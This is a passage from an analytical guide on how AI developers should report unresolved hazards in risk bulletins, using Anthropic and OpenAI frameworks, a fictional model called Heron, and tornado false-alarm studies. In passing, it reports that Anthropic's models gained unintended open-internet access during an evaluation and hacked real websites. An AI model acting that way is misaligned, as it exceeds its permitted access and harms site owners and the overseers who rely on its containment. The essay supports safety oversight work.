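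Superfund is a closer match in this respect, because the company responsible for the pollution often pays for the cleanup and would benefit from a favourable review. The company may do much of the technical work, but EPA decides whether the cleanup protects people and the environment. An AI developer usually makes the equivalent decision about its own model, sometimes with advice from outside reviewers.

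## How to report an unresolved hazard in the next bulletin

An unresolved hazard should stay in the bulletin until somebody has the evidence to settle it. But if a developer reprints its last entry, readers can't tell whether staff looked again and found nothing new or forgot about the hazard. The entry has to show how old the evidence is and what has happened since.

### The parts of an entry

A useful entry has eight parts. The examples continue the story of Heron and the hospital network.

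| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The hazard | A criminal with ordinary skills uses Heron to break into a hospital network. |
| Its status | Inconclusive |
| Date and model version of the last assessment | March, on Heron 1.0, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt |
| What the testers found | Heron finished six of the nine steps before time ran out. |
| What has changed since | The developer retrained Heron in May. A hobbyist released software for running several copies together in June. |
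| Precautions in force | A filter blocks requests for help with network attacks. Staff last checked it in June. |
| What evidence would change the status | *Shown* if Heron completes all nine steps. *Ruled out* if strong testers with 50 million tokens can't get it past step six and extra tokens have stopped helping. |
| Next review | 1 October, or sooner if a new tool gets Heron past step six |

The status describes the evidence, so it should be separate from any rating of the risk. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low". Readers can't tell from that rating whether testers had ruled the capability out or Anthropic thought harm unlikely for some other reason. Its rating for novel chemical and biological weapons, "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", is more informative because readers can see from it that the evidence is weak.

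A developer can write "No known changes" under changes, as long as it also explains how it looked for them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August edition, points out that Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during an evaluation. They hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review. Before that review, Anthropic could have honestly written that it knew of no such incidents, but this would have been weak evidence that there weren't any.

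The developer also needs to check that its precautions are working. In February Anthropic listed real-time classifiers among its protections against biological weapons. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in August. An entry giving the date of the last check and listing any users the classifiers didn't cover might have led someone to find the gap sooner.

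A developer that can't publish a finding because it would help an attacker should keep the entry and mark what it has left out. Anthropic's policy requires the company to disclose that each redaction exists, and the company aims to give a brief reason. A reader who sees "finding withheld for public safety" at least knows that somebody ran a test.

### What Anthropic's Risk Reports contain

Anthropic's Risk Reports are probably the nearest thing to a hazard bulletin that an AI developer publishes. Under version 3.4 of the policy, each report must describe the threat models, the evaluation results for each covered model, and the safeguards and how well they work. Anthropic must then assess the remaining risk from each threat, give an overall assessment, explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and outline its plans for further monitoring.

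Anthropic published the August edition on 14 August, but its coverage date is 15 July. Claude Opus 5 came out between those dates, so Anthropic didn't have to cover it. Anthropic may add more recent information to a report but doesn't promise that this information will be complete. A coverage date is useful because it shows when the information stops. But a report with a July coverage date could include a test result from March, so each entry still needs its own test date.

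The policy also requires Anthropic to look back at the previous report. It must discuss:

- noteworthy changes in its safeguards, including temporary lapses;
- decisions to start using powerful models internally between reports; and
- changes to its Frontier Safety Roadmap (a public list of safety goals) and any goals it missed.

The first of these rules should reveal a gap like the one in the contractors' chats. But nothing on the list requires Anthropic to revisit the questions that the last report left open. The next report could cover the same threat in general terms and never mention a test that Anthropic had hoped to build. A list of the last report's open questions, each with an answer or the words "still open", would fix this with little work.

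Anthropic already does something similar when it releases a model. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 has separate sections, one for biology and one for AI research, on how the new model affects the analysis in the latest Risk Report. Such sections would be just as useful when there is no new model.

### One hazard from February to August

Automated AI research is a good hazard to trace because Anthropic's evidence about it got weaker between the two reports. In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from being able to fully automate AI research. It also hoped to develop new ways of assessing the risk, especially as the current ones saturated, but the report's summary gives no date for doing so.

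Anthropic then clarified the threshold in April. According to its log of policy changes, the February wording about compressing two years of AI progress into one could have meant doubling either researchers' productivity or the rate of progress in AI capabilities, and Anthropic meant the second. In an example now included in the policy, computing and algorithms normally improve enough for a ninefold gain in a year, so doubling the rate of progress would mean two ninefold gains in a year, or 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily achieve that.

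In its review, published in May, METR found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR prepared two versions of the review because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and it recommended that readers use the original. A developer that corrects an old bulletin should likewise keep the first version available and date the correction, so that later readers know what the developer originally claimed.

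By August, Anthropic's most concrete tests had saturated, leaving it less confident about a new internal model, Model 2. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. On a general index of capability, however, it was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month's progress. Mowshowitz guesses that the index understates the improvement, but it's hard to be sure because Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview on the researcher test, which suggests that small differences on that test don't mean much.

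Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) says Anthropic also reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but, in its view, not yet twice as fast. That is a measure of research speed, while the threshold is about the rate of progress, so a reader needs to know both.

Anthropic did reasonably well to keep this hazard in the report, disclose that its confidence had fallen, and explain why. But an outsider can follow what happened only by piecing together two long reports (the August edition has 186 pages), a log of policy changes and METR's review. A half-page entry could have listed the saturated tests, the clarified threshold and METR's objection under "what has changed since".

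Outside reviews are especially easy to overlook because they usually arrive between bulletins. Jurkovic and colleagues published their review of the August misalignment section on 20 October, more than two months after the report came out. Unless Anthropic records and responds to their criticisms in the next edition, most readers of that edition won't know about them.

### Dropping a hazard because there is no news

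Bulletin writers tend to focus on what is new, so a hazard with no new evidence is the easiest to leave out. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, seems to have left out biology and chemistry in this way.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorts models into three zones: green for routine use with monitoring, yellow for stronger safeguards and controlled release, and red for a halt. For biological and chemical risks, it could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone, and it said that a fuller answer would need detailed threat modelling and a deeper assessment. This is a good way to report an inconclusive result because readers can see what work remains.

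The laboratory presents version 1.5, from February 2026, as an updated assessment of five risks: cyberattacks, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. Biology and chemistry aren't among them, so this edition doesn't resolve the earlier doubt. The laboratory may have had no new results in those fields, and updating only five subjects is reasonable. But someone who reads only the newer edition could easily assume the question had been settled or had never come up.

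One line would have prevented this: "Biology and chemistry: not reassessed since July 2025; we still cannot rule out the yellow zone."

### Presenting old evidence as new

A recent publication date can obscure the age of the models tested. Hong and colleagues published their laboratory trial in 2026 but used models from mid-2025. If a developer wrote in December 2026 that "a 2026 trial found no significant benefit to novices", the statement would be true, but most readers would think the trial had tested 2026 models.

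If a developer cites one trial in three consecutive bulletins, a casual reader may think that three tests found nothing. The developer can avoid this by giving the dates of the trial and the model each time, or by writing "no new evidence since the last bulletin".

Anthropic handled the distinction well in a September 2026 report on misuse, quoted in The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026). Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had been well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It added that "we cannot make that same assurance" for today's models. It could have cited only the reassuring results for the older models and let readers assume they still applied.

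### Letting "not shown" become "safe"

This error usually happens in stages. Each writer shortens what the last one wrote, and no single step looks like a lie. Heron's testers might report that it "did not complete the attack in the time allowed". The bulletin's writer changes this to "no evidence that Heron can carry out the attack", the press office shortens that to "Heron can't carry out the attack", and a customer concludes that Heron is safe to connect to a hospital network.

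The first step can happen within one document. In the February report's summary table, Anthropic attached "substantial uncertainty" to its low rating for novel weapons. Just below the table, it wrote that "risks are low for each of our priority threat models", which leaves out the uncertainty, though it doesn't claim safety. The Next Web similarly reported that Anthropic had rated the risk from misalignment as "very low" in February, although the full rating was "very low but not negligible".

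To prevent this, the developer can put the status in the entry's heading and require every summary to use the same word. A heading such as "Biological help to novices: inconclusive" is hard to shorten into something reassuring. The person who ran the test should also approve the summary, since they are the most likely to notice a missing qualification.

### Raising the alarm without giving the reason

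A negative result becomes less informative as it ages, so a developer may reasonably raise its estimate of the danger without new evidence. If Heron's developer raises a rating from "low" to "moderate" for this reason but doesn't explain why, readers will probably think that a test went badly or that somebody misused the model.

If the bulletin doesn't explain why a rating rose, readers may count the same uncertainty twice. An insurer that had already allowed for the age of the test might treat the new rating as fresh evidence and raise its own estimate again. And if the next test finds nothing, people will think the developer raised a false alarm, when it had only admitted that it knew less than before. The developer can avoid both problems by writing: "We raised this rating because the last test is six months old. We have no new evidence that Heron has the capability."

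Anthropic gave a reason like this in August, when it raised its rating for misalignment to "low". In Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic thought its argument supported "very low" but chose "low" because of increased uncertainty. Axios's headline was that Anthropic "sees AI risks rising". That describes the rating fairly, but people who read only the headline won't know how much of the change came from uncertainty.

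### Stating what would change the conclusion

Developers most often leave out a statement of what evidence would change a hazard's status. In 2025 AI Lab Watch criticised companies' evaluation reports for this omission. The companies published scores, some of them high, and concluded that their models were acceptable, but they usually didn't explain how the conclusion followed or what result would have changed it. Mowshowitz was still raising much the same issue about Mythos 5.2 in November 2026.

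Anthropic has said that it can't specify the decisive evaluations in detail beforehand. That's a fair point about models that don't exist yet, but a developer that has already seen a model's score on a test and decided it was low enough should be able to say what score would have been too high.

Anthropic has been more specific about automated research. Models count as able to replace its researchers only if they can do so at no more than five times the cost. Progress counts as dramatically accelerated only if Anthropic observes or expects twice the normal rate and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. The rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect and the fastest rate over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. These criteria are demanding, and Anthropic might recognise a doubling late, but outsiders can at least argue about whether the evidence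 meets them.

Writing the criteria down doesn't guarantee that a developer will follow them. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic and its competitors to change or get around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. A developer needs some freedom to correct a bad criterion, but when it changes one, it should print the old and new wording side by side in the next bulletin and say whether the status would have changed under the old wording.

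### Three entries on biological help to novices

Suppose Heron's developer has run one trial of whether the model helps novices make a known biological weapon, and the trial was inconclusive. The developer counts a doubling of a novice's chance of success as meaningful help. Its first entry, in April, reads:

> **Biological help to novices: inconclusive.** We last tested this in February and March, on Heron 1.0 with its refusals removed. In a harmless imitation of the work, 6 of 60 novices with Heron succeeded, against 4 of 60 with only the internet. The 95% interval for Heron's effect runs from less than half the internet-only success rate to five times that rate. We know of no relevant changes since the trial. We put the chance that Heron gives meaningful help at about 17%. A filter blocks detailed requests about dangerous pathogens for all users, and we last checked it on 20 March. A trial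 with 460 people in each group will start in June. We will change the status to "shown" if the whole 95% interval in a new trial is above a doubling of the success rate, and to "ruled out" if the whole interval is below it. We will next review this entry on 1 July.

The developer chose 460 people in each group because another small trial would probably be inconclusive. If Heron makes no difference and about one novice in 15 succeeds, a trial of that size has roughly an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate. About 50 people in each group would be enough if the testers used an easier task that 40% of novices can finish, but success on that task would be weaker evidence of the real danger.

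By July the developer has retrained Heron, so the trial no longer describes the current model:

> **Biological help to novices: inconclusive, and out of date since May**
>
> We last tested this in February and March, on Heron 1.0 with its refusals removed. In a harmless imitation of the work, 6 of 60 novices with Heron succeeded, against 4 of 60 with only the internet. The 95% interval for the success rate with Heron runs from less than half the internet-only rate to five times that rate. We retrained Heron in May, and nobody has tested the new version, Heron 1.1, for this hazard. In June a hobbyist released software that lets several copies work together. We now put the chance of meaningful help at about 24%, up from 17%, because we assume that new tools and methods add a 3% chance each month. We have no new evidence that Heron helps novices. The filter still covers all users, and we last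 checked it on 18 June. The larger trial did not start in June because we could not get enough laboratory space. We now expect it to start in September. As before, the status will change to "shown" if the interval is wholly above a doubling, or to "ruled out" if it is wholly below. We will next review this hazard on 1 October.

Nothing new arrives over the summer. The October entry should therefore look much like the July one:

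> **Biological help to novices: inconclusive, and stale since May.** We searched for published trials, reviewed misuse reports and asked two outside biosecurity groups, but found no new evidence since the July bulletin. We last tested this in February and March, on Heron 1.0 with its refusals removed. In a harmless imitation of the work, 6 of 60 novices with Heron succeeded, against 4 of 60 with only the internet. The 95% interval runs from less than half the internet-only success rate to five times that rate. Nobody has tested Heron 1.1, the current version, or the June software for running several copies together. We have raised our estimate of the chance of meaningful help from 24% to about 31%, only because another three months have passed. The filter still covers all users, and we last checked it on 22 September. The larger trial has still not started. If it has not begun by 1 December,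 we will restrict help with laboratory troubleshooting to vetted users. We will change the status to "shown" if the interval lies wholly above a doubling of the success rate, or to "ruled out" if it lies wholly below. We will next review this entry on 1 January.

All three entries give the same description of the trial, so anyone comparing them can see that the evidence hasn't grown. The December deadline means another delay will have a consequence, even if the developer learns nothing about Heron in the meantime.

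A careless developer might have written this in October instead:

> **Biological safety**
>
> Rigorous testing, including a randomised trial, has found that Heron does not give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Because AI is progressing rapidly, we have raised our risk level from low to moderate. We continue to monitor the risk closely.

"Has found" makes a trial from February and March sound recent, and the entry doesn't mention that it tested an older version of Heron. The trial didn't rule out meaningful help from Heron, since the interval included a fivefold increase. The "rapid pace of AI progress" could refer to a new attack or just to three months having passed, and a reader may wonder why the risk has gone up if Heron doesn't help. The bulletin also no longer mentions the larger trial, so nobody outside the company will know to ask in January why it never started.

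## When a warning may be lowered or withdrawn

If a developer keeps every unresolved hazard in its bulletin, the bulletin will grow with each edition, and the developer will eventually have good reason to lower or withdraw some of the warnings. It might do so on any of five grounds, not all of which give readers a reason to worry less.

| Ground | Invented example | What kind of reason it is | What the entry should show |
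|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger test finds nothing | Expert testers with 50 million tokens can't get Heron past step six. | Evidence about the model's ability | "Ruled out", with the date |
| Safeguards contain the danger | A filter stops nearly every request for help with the attack. | Evidence about the risk, but not about the ability | The same status, with a lower risk rating |
| The model is gone | The developer deletes the only copies of Heron's weights. | A change in the world | Closed, with the names of any successors |
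| The threat model was wrong | Heron can enter the hospital network, but nobody can reach the life-support machines from there. | Evidence about the harm | Withdrawn, with the new analysis |
| The developer redefined the category | The developer stops listing attacks on hospitals. | A decision about the list | Removed, with the last status and the reason |

### Grounds that rest on evidence

A stronger test has to fix whatever made the earlier one inconclusive. If Heron ran out of time, a run with twenty times as many tokens is a stronger test, while another run with the same budget mostly repeats the old one. Suppose the chance that a model is dangerous is still 16.7% after a weak test. If a new test that catches 80% of dangerous models finds nothing, that chance falls to 3.8%, or to 2.0% if the test catches 90%.

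Neither Astra nor Claude Opus 4 is a precedent for lowering a classification on the basis of a better test that found no dangerous capability. New evidence raised Astra's status in 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that the model was Critical. Anthropic could have dropped its provisional protections for Claude Opus 4 if later tests had cleared the model, but it now plans to keep them.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework doesn't set a separate standard for moving a model to a lower risk tier either. It explains how OpenAI decides that a model has reached a tier, and reports that OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

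Good safeguards justify lowering a model's risk rating, but the developer should not change its hazard status. OpenAI released Astra once it judged the safeguards sufficient, but still classified the model as Critical. Keeping the status matters because someone who steals the weights can run the model without its filters. Safeguards can also lapse, as Anthropic's biology filters did on contractors' chats. If the developer has kept the hazard status, it then only has to raise the risk rating again.

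Deleting a model removes the danger only if nobody else has a copy and no successor has the same ability. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, if a model is below the High threshold, the versions that OpenAI fine-tunes, compresses or distils from it (distilling means training a new model to imitate an old one) ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to think that their capabilities have increased significantly. This rule carries a favourable result over to a model's descendants, and a warning should carry over in the same way. Otherwise Heron's developer could clear its bulletin by retiring Heron 1.0 and selling Heron 1.1.

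A faulty threat model is a good reason to withdraw a warning, but it's easy to misuse because it depends more on judgement than on a test. If nobody can reach the hospital's life-support machines, that rules out one route to harm, but criminals might still use Heron to lock the hospital's patient records and demand a ransom. Before withdrawing the warning, the developer should check what else someone could do with the same ability.

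### How OpenAI redrew its list

Redefining a risk category changes what the developer tracks, but the model may be just as dangerous as before. In April 2025, OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which dropped persuasion as a tracked category and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a new list of "Research Categories".

According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI's recent models had reached a "medium" rating for persuasion. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it wouldn't release a model that posed more than a medium risk. A higher persuasion rating could therefore have blocked a release. Version 2 also abolished the "low" and "medium" ratings, which OpenAI said had played no operational part in its work.

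OpenAI gave several reasons for dropping persuasion:

- The risks didn't meet the framework's definition of severe harm.
- Many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole, such as standards and laws for showing where digital content came from. OpenAI was supporting work on both.
- OpenAI already banned the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and it would go on investigating influence operations and studying how persuasive its models were.

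These are reasons to handle persuasion elsewhere, but they are not evidence that the models had become less persuasive or that the "medium" rating had been a mistake.

The argument from severity is reasonable but incomplete. Even a successful campaign to sway an election would not usually kill thousands of people, but persuasion can also be one step in a larger attack. OpenAI recognises this in the same document, where it counts successful social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) as part of *long-range autonomy*, a model's ability to carry out a long attack without human direction. Society does need to respond to AI persuasion, but it can respond better if developers measure how persuasive their models are.

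OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons for a different reason. Among other conditions, it tracks a capability only if it can be measured, and it argued that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also pointed to physical barriers such as the need for fissile material. Yet OpenAI thought nuclear risks were probably much more severe than radiological ones, and promised to prioritize nuclear risks in its research.

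OpenAI measures tracked capabilities at every deployment the framework covers, and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold. For research categories, it works on threat models and better tests, and its Safety Advisory Group periodically reviews the findings. OpenAI also still builds in refusals of dangerous weapons requests and tests how well they work. The research list is a bit like the "Unassigned" status for a volcano without enough instruments, because it keeps a hazard visible while nobody can measure it properly. OpenAI put persuasion on neither list.

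Fortune reported that safety experts were divided over the new version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Some praised its clearer categories and its attention to newer threats, such as models that copy themselves or evade safeguards. Others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, had concerns. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded key risk areas. He also warned readers not to rely on the framework's list of changes, which he called incomplete, although it does record the changes to persuasion and nuclear weapons.

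A developer can also weaken a warning by raising the threshold while keeping the category. AI Lab Watch was moderately worried about OpenAI's new thresholds, especially for cybersecurity, because that was the only category in which a high score triggered safeguards against a misaligned model. If OpenAI set that threshold too high, it would delay those safeguards as well as the ones against cyber misuse.

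In May 2026, OpenAI brought persuasion back as a risk category under the name "harmful manipulation". Its governance framework, which is its document on legal compliance, lists this as a systemic risk that includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI still calls its approach exploratory, has set no risk tiers for manipulation, and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. It seems to have restored the category after 13 months more because of its legal duties than because of any new finding about its models.

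The same document covers nuclear and radiological weapons, but its tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI explains the gap by repeating its 2025 account of classified information and physical barriers almost word for word. This suggests that it had made little progress that it could describe publicly in measuring the hazard.

OpenAI could have kept the record accurate with one line in a bulletin: "Persuasion: last rated medium; removed in April 2025 because it falls outside our definition of severe harm; no new evidence that the risk has fallen." OpenAI now promises to publish its reasons for material changes to the governance framework within 30 days. That should help if OpenAI also states any questions the change leaves unanswered.

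OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework will also need such a record. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI began the rewrite as its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in the existing framework, which mostly dated from 2023. A rewrite at that point can fix real faults, but by then the developer also knows which definitions would be inconvenient.

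A developer that redefines its capability thresholds may end up with more of them. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its threshold definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance, and in April 2026 it added another kind of capability level in some fields.

### What happened to Anthropic's open questions

Anthropic replaced its thresholds in February 2026 without settling some questions about the old ones. The doubt about Opus 4 and known weapons remains, but it matters less under the new policy because the stronger protections stay in place regardless.

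The old question about automated AI research no longer applied once Anthropic changed the threshold. The old threshold was the ability to do the whole job of one entry-level researcher, and Anthropic had relied mainly on its staff survey to judge that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short. The new threshold requires models to replace *all* Anthropic's researchers or automation to speed up AI progress dramatically, so a model could meet the old threshold without meeting the new one. Anthropic's later judgment that Opus 4.6 was far from fully automating AI research could therefore be true whether or not the model met the old threshold.

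The new threshold is better in one respect, because a dramatic acceleration meets it even if people still do part of the work. The lapse probably did little harm for Opus 4.6, since METR judged from other evidence that the risk was very low. But Anthropic no longer had to answer the old question for the more capable models that followed.

Doubt about *novel* weapons remained after the change, and Anthropic was still assessing Mythos 5.2 for this ability in November. Of the other two open questions, one lost most of its practical importance, and the other disappeared without a better answer than the survey had given.

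### When a competitor has released the same capability

A *marginal-risk clause* in OpenAI's framework allows the company to weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, since attackers can then switch to that system.

OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust its safeguards in that field only if it:

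- judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change; and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The requirement about overall risk is the hardest to satisfy. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of attackers and a competitor's stop 40%. If every attacker can use either model equally well, weakening OpenAI's safeguards so that they stop only 45% might add little harm, because nearly everyone who gets past them could have used the competitor's model anyway. But if 100 attackers can use only OpenAI's model, perhaps because the competitor's isn't available where they live or isn't good enough, the number who get past the safeguards would rise from 10 to 55. Two models can both count as High and still differ a lot in what they let an attacker do, so OpenAI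 would need to compare the models themselves.

OpenAI requires its safeguards to be stronger than the competitor's to avoid a race to the bottom. But if every developer adopted the same clause, they could all gradually weaken their safeguards until they were only slightly stronger than those of the least careful company.

A competitor's release can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group makes an ordinary decision about whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to acknowledge publicly when that factor changes the decision. The clause would be a stronger protection if its conditions applied to these decisions too.

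OpenAI shouldn't lower the warning even when it can justify weaker safeguards, because a second company with the same dangerous capability makes the hazard more widespread.

### Ignored alarms and other costs of keeping a warning

People may stop responding to warnings if too many turn out to be false. Researchers have studied this with tornadoes, because the US National Weather Service keeps records of its warnings and about three in four are false alarms. The *false-alarm ratio* is the share of warnings with no tornado.

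*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) used a regression to compare tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 in parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios, holding other factors constant. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher (roughly a typical difference between areas), a tornado could be expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more. The ranges cover different ways of drawing the areas and choosing the periods.

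Simmons and Sutter estimated that the fall in the national false-alarm ratio between 1986 and 2004 reduced deaths by 4% to 11%. But false alarms and the length of advance notice had effects of about the same size, so they thought the Weather Service couldn't reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by issuing fewer warnings and missing more of them.

The Weather Service found signs of the same problem after a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, in 2011. Many residents had become desensitised to the sirens because they seemed to go off often, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

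Later surveys gave conflicting results. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, noted that casualty figures are only indirect evidence about behaviour, since they don't show who took shelter. Within a month of each tornado warning, they asked people what they had done. A county's false-alarm ratio predicted whether people took protective action, but not how common they *thought* false alarms were. That is odd if false alarms affect behaviour because residents notice them and lose trust, so something else about those counties might explain part of the effect.

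Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,100 adults in 12 south-eastern states and found no such link. A county's false-alarm ratio didn't predict whether people took protective action, and people who believed false alarms were more common were *more* likely to act. But the average participant lived in a county where about 87% of warnings were false, and about 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning was false. The surveys therefore mostly compared high ratios with very high ones, and provide little evidence about what would happen if false alarms became rare.

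Together, these findings make it plausible that false alarms lead to deaths, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and even more uncertain for AI. Residents can usually tell by the next morning that no tornado came, whereas readers of an AI bulletin may wait years to learn whether a warning was justified. They are more likely to lose interest in the bulletin than to discover that it was wrong.

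Trainor and colleagues also point out that the Weather Service has no mechanism for telling the public that a warning was a false alarm, or why. When an AI developer withdraws a warning, it can easily avoid this problem by publishing a notice that explains what changed. Without a notice, people may conclude that the original warning was careless, even if it was sensible given the evidence at the time.

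Ignored alarms are one problem. Another is that a filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens will also block some people working on vaccines for as long as the warning keeps the filter in place.

Old warnings can also take attention from worse hazards. Suppose a team has 36 open hazards and can run 12 thorough tests a year. If it tests them all equally often, it will test each one every three years. It could instead test the 12 that could do the most harm every year, but then it would have no tests left for the other 24.

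These are good arguments against treating every open entry as an alarm, but much weaker ones against keeping the entry. One line in an appendix takes little attention and blocks nobody's research. The developer can list its worst hazards first and drop a burdensome safeguard that is no longer worthwhile, while keeping the status of the other hazards on record.

### Raising at 10% and lowering at 3%

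If a developer raises and withdraws a warning at the same level, small changes in the estimate can make the warning come and go. A *two-level rule* avoids this by raising the warning at one level and withdrawing it only at a lower one. Between the two levels, the warning stays as it was. A thermostat often works similarly, turning the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20 so that the boiler doesn't start and stop every few minutes.

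Suppose Heron's developer raises a warning when the chance of danger reaches 10% and lowers it when the chance falls to 3%. It has just tested a new version for the first time and estimates the chance at 4.8%, so no warning is in force. Each month there is a 3% chance that a danger comes within reach. The developer runs a quick test in March and again in April that catches 30% of dangerous models, then a thorough test in May that catches 80%. Each test's chance of catching a dangerous model is the same whether or not the other tests missed it. None of the three tests finds anything.

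| Date | What has happened | Estimate | Warning with one level, at 10% | Warning with two levels, at 10% and 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | First test | 4.8% | Off | Off |
| 1 February | A month has passed | 7.6% | Off | Off |
| 1 March | A month has passed | 10.4% | On | On |
| 2 March | Quick test | 7.5% | Off | On |
| 1 April | A month has passed | 10.3% | On | On |
| 2 April | Quick test | 7.4% | Off | On |
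| 1 May | A month has passed | 10.2% | On | On |
| 2 May | Thorough test | 2.2% | Off | Off |

With one level, the warning changes six times in about two months, although nobody learns much until the thorough test. Using two levels reduces this to two changes. If the developer doesn't test again, the warning returns on 1 August, when the estimate reaches 10.8%.

The lower level also determines how good a test has to be. If the estimate is 10%, a test that finds nothing can bring it down to 3% only if it catches at least 72% of dangerous models. If the estimate is 20%, the test must catch about 88%. A developer can therefore say before a test whether a clean result would be enough to end the warning.

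The rule requires less evidence to raise a warning than to lower it. This makes sense if missing a danger is much worse than raising a false alarm, and if switching a precaution off and on again is expensive.

The cost of stopping and restarting monitoring can help in choosing the gap between the levels. In the earlier example, monitoring costs $100 million a year and pays for itself when the chance of danger is above 10%. If the developer stops monitoring at 7.5% and doesn't test again, the estimate returns to 10% in less than a month, and the pause saves only about $0.9 million after subtracting the extra expected harm. If it stops at 3%, it can pause for about two and a half months and save about $7 million. Setting the lower level at 3% is therefore about right if stopping and restarting costs $7 million, and too strict if it costs much less.

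The rule can also keep a warning for too long. Suppose the developer tests every month with a test that catches half of dangerous models, and *h* is still 3%. If the model keeps passing, the estimate settles into a cycle, rising to 6% before each test and falling to 3.1% after it. A warning already in force would never end, even though a model with the same estimates but no warning would never get one. If the warning requires monitoring, the developer spends $100 million a year to prevent about $45 million of expected loss.

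A developer in this position may be tempted to adjust the numbers. Starting from 10%, a test with a sensitivity of 70% lowers the estimate to 3.2%, which keeps the warning in place, but assuming a sensitivity of 75% lowers it to 2.7%, which is enough to remove the warning. Hardly anyone can measure the sensitivity of an AI evaluation that precisely, so someone outside the company should set the figure before the test.

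Running a stronger test would be better. If the model passed a test that catches 80% of dangerous models, the estimated probability that it is dangerous would fall from 6% to 1.3%, and the warning could be withdrawn. Until then, the developer can stop the monitoring, because it is no longer worthwhile, and leave the warning in the bulletin with an explanation of why the monitoring stopped.
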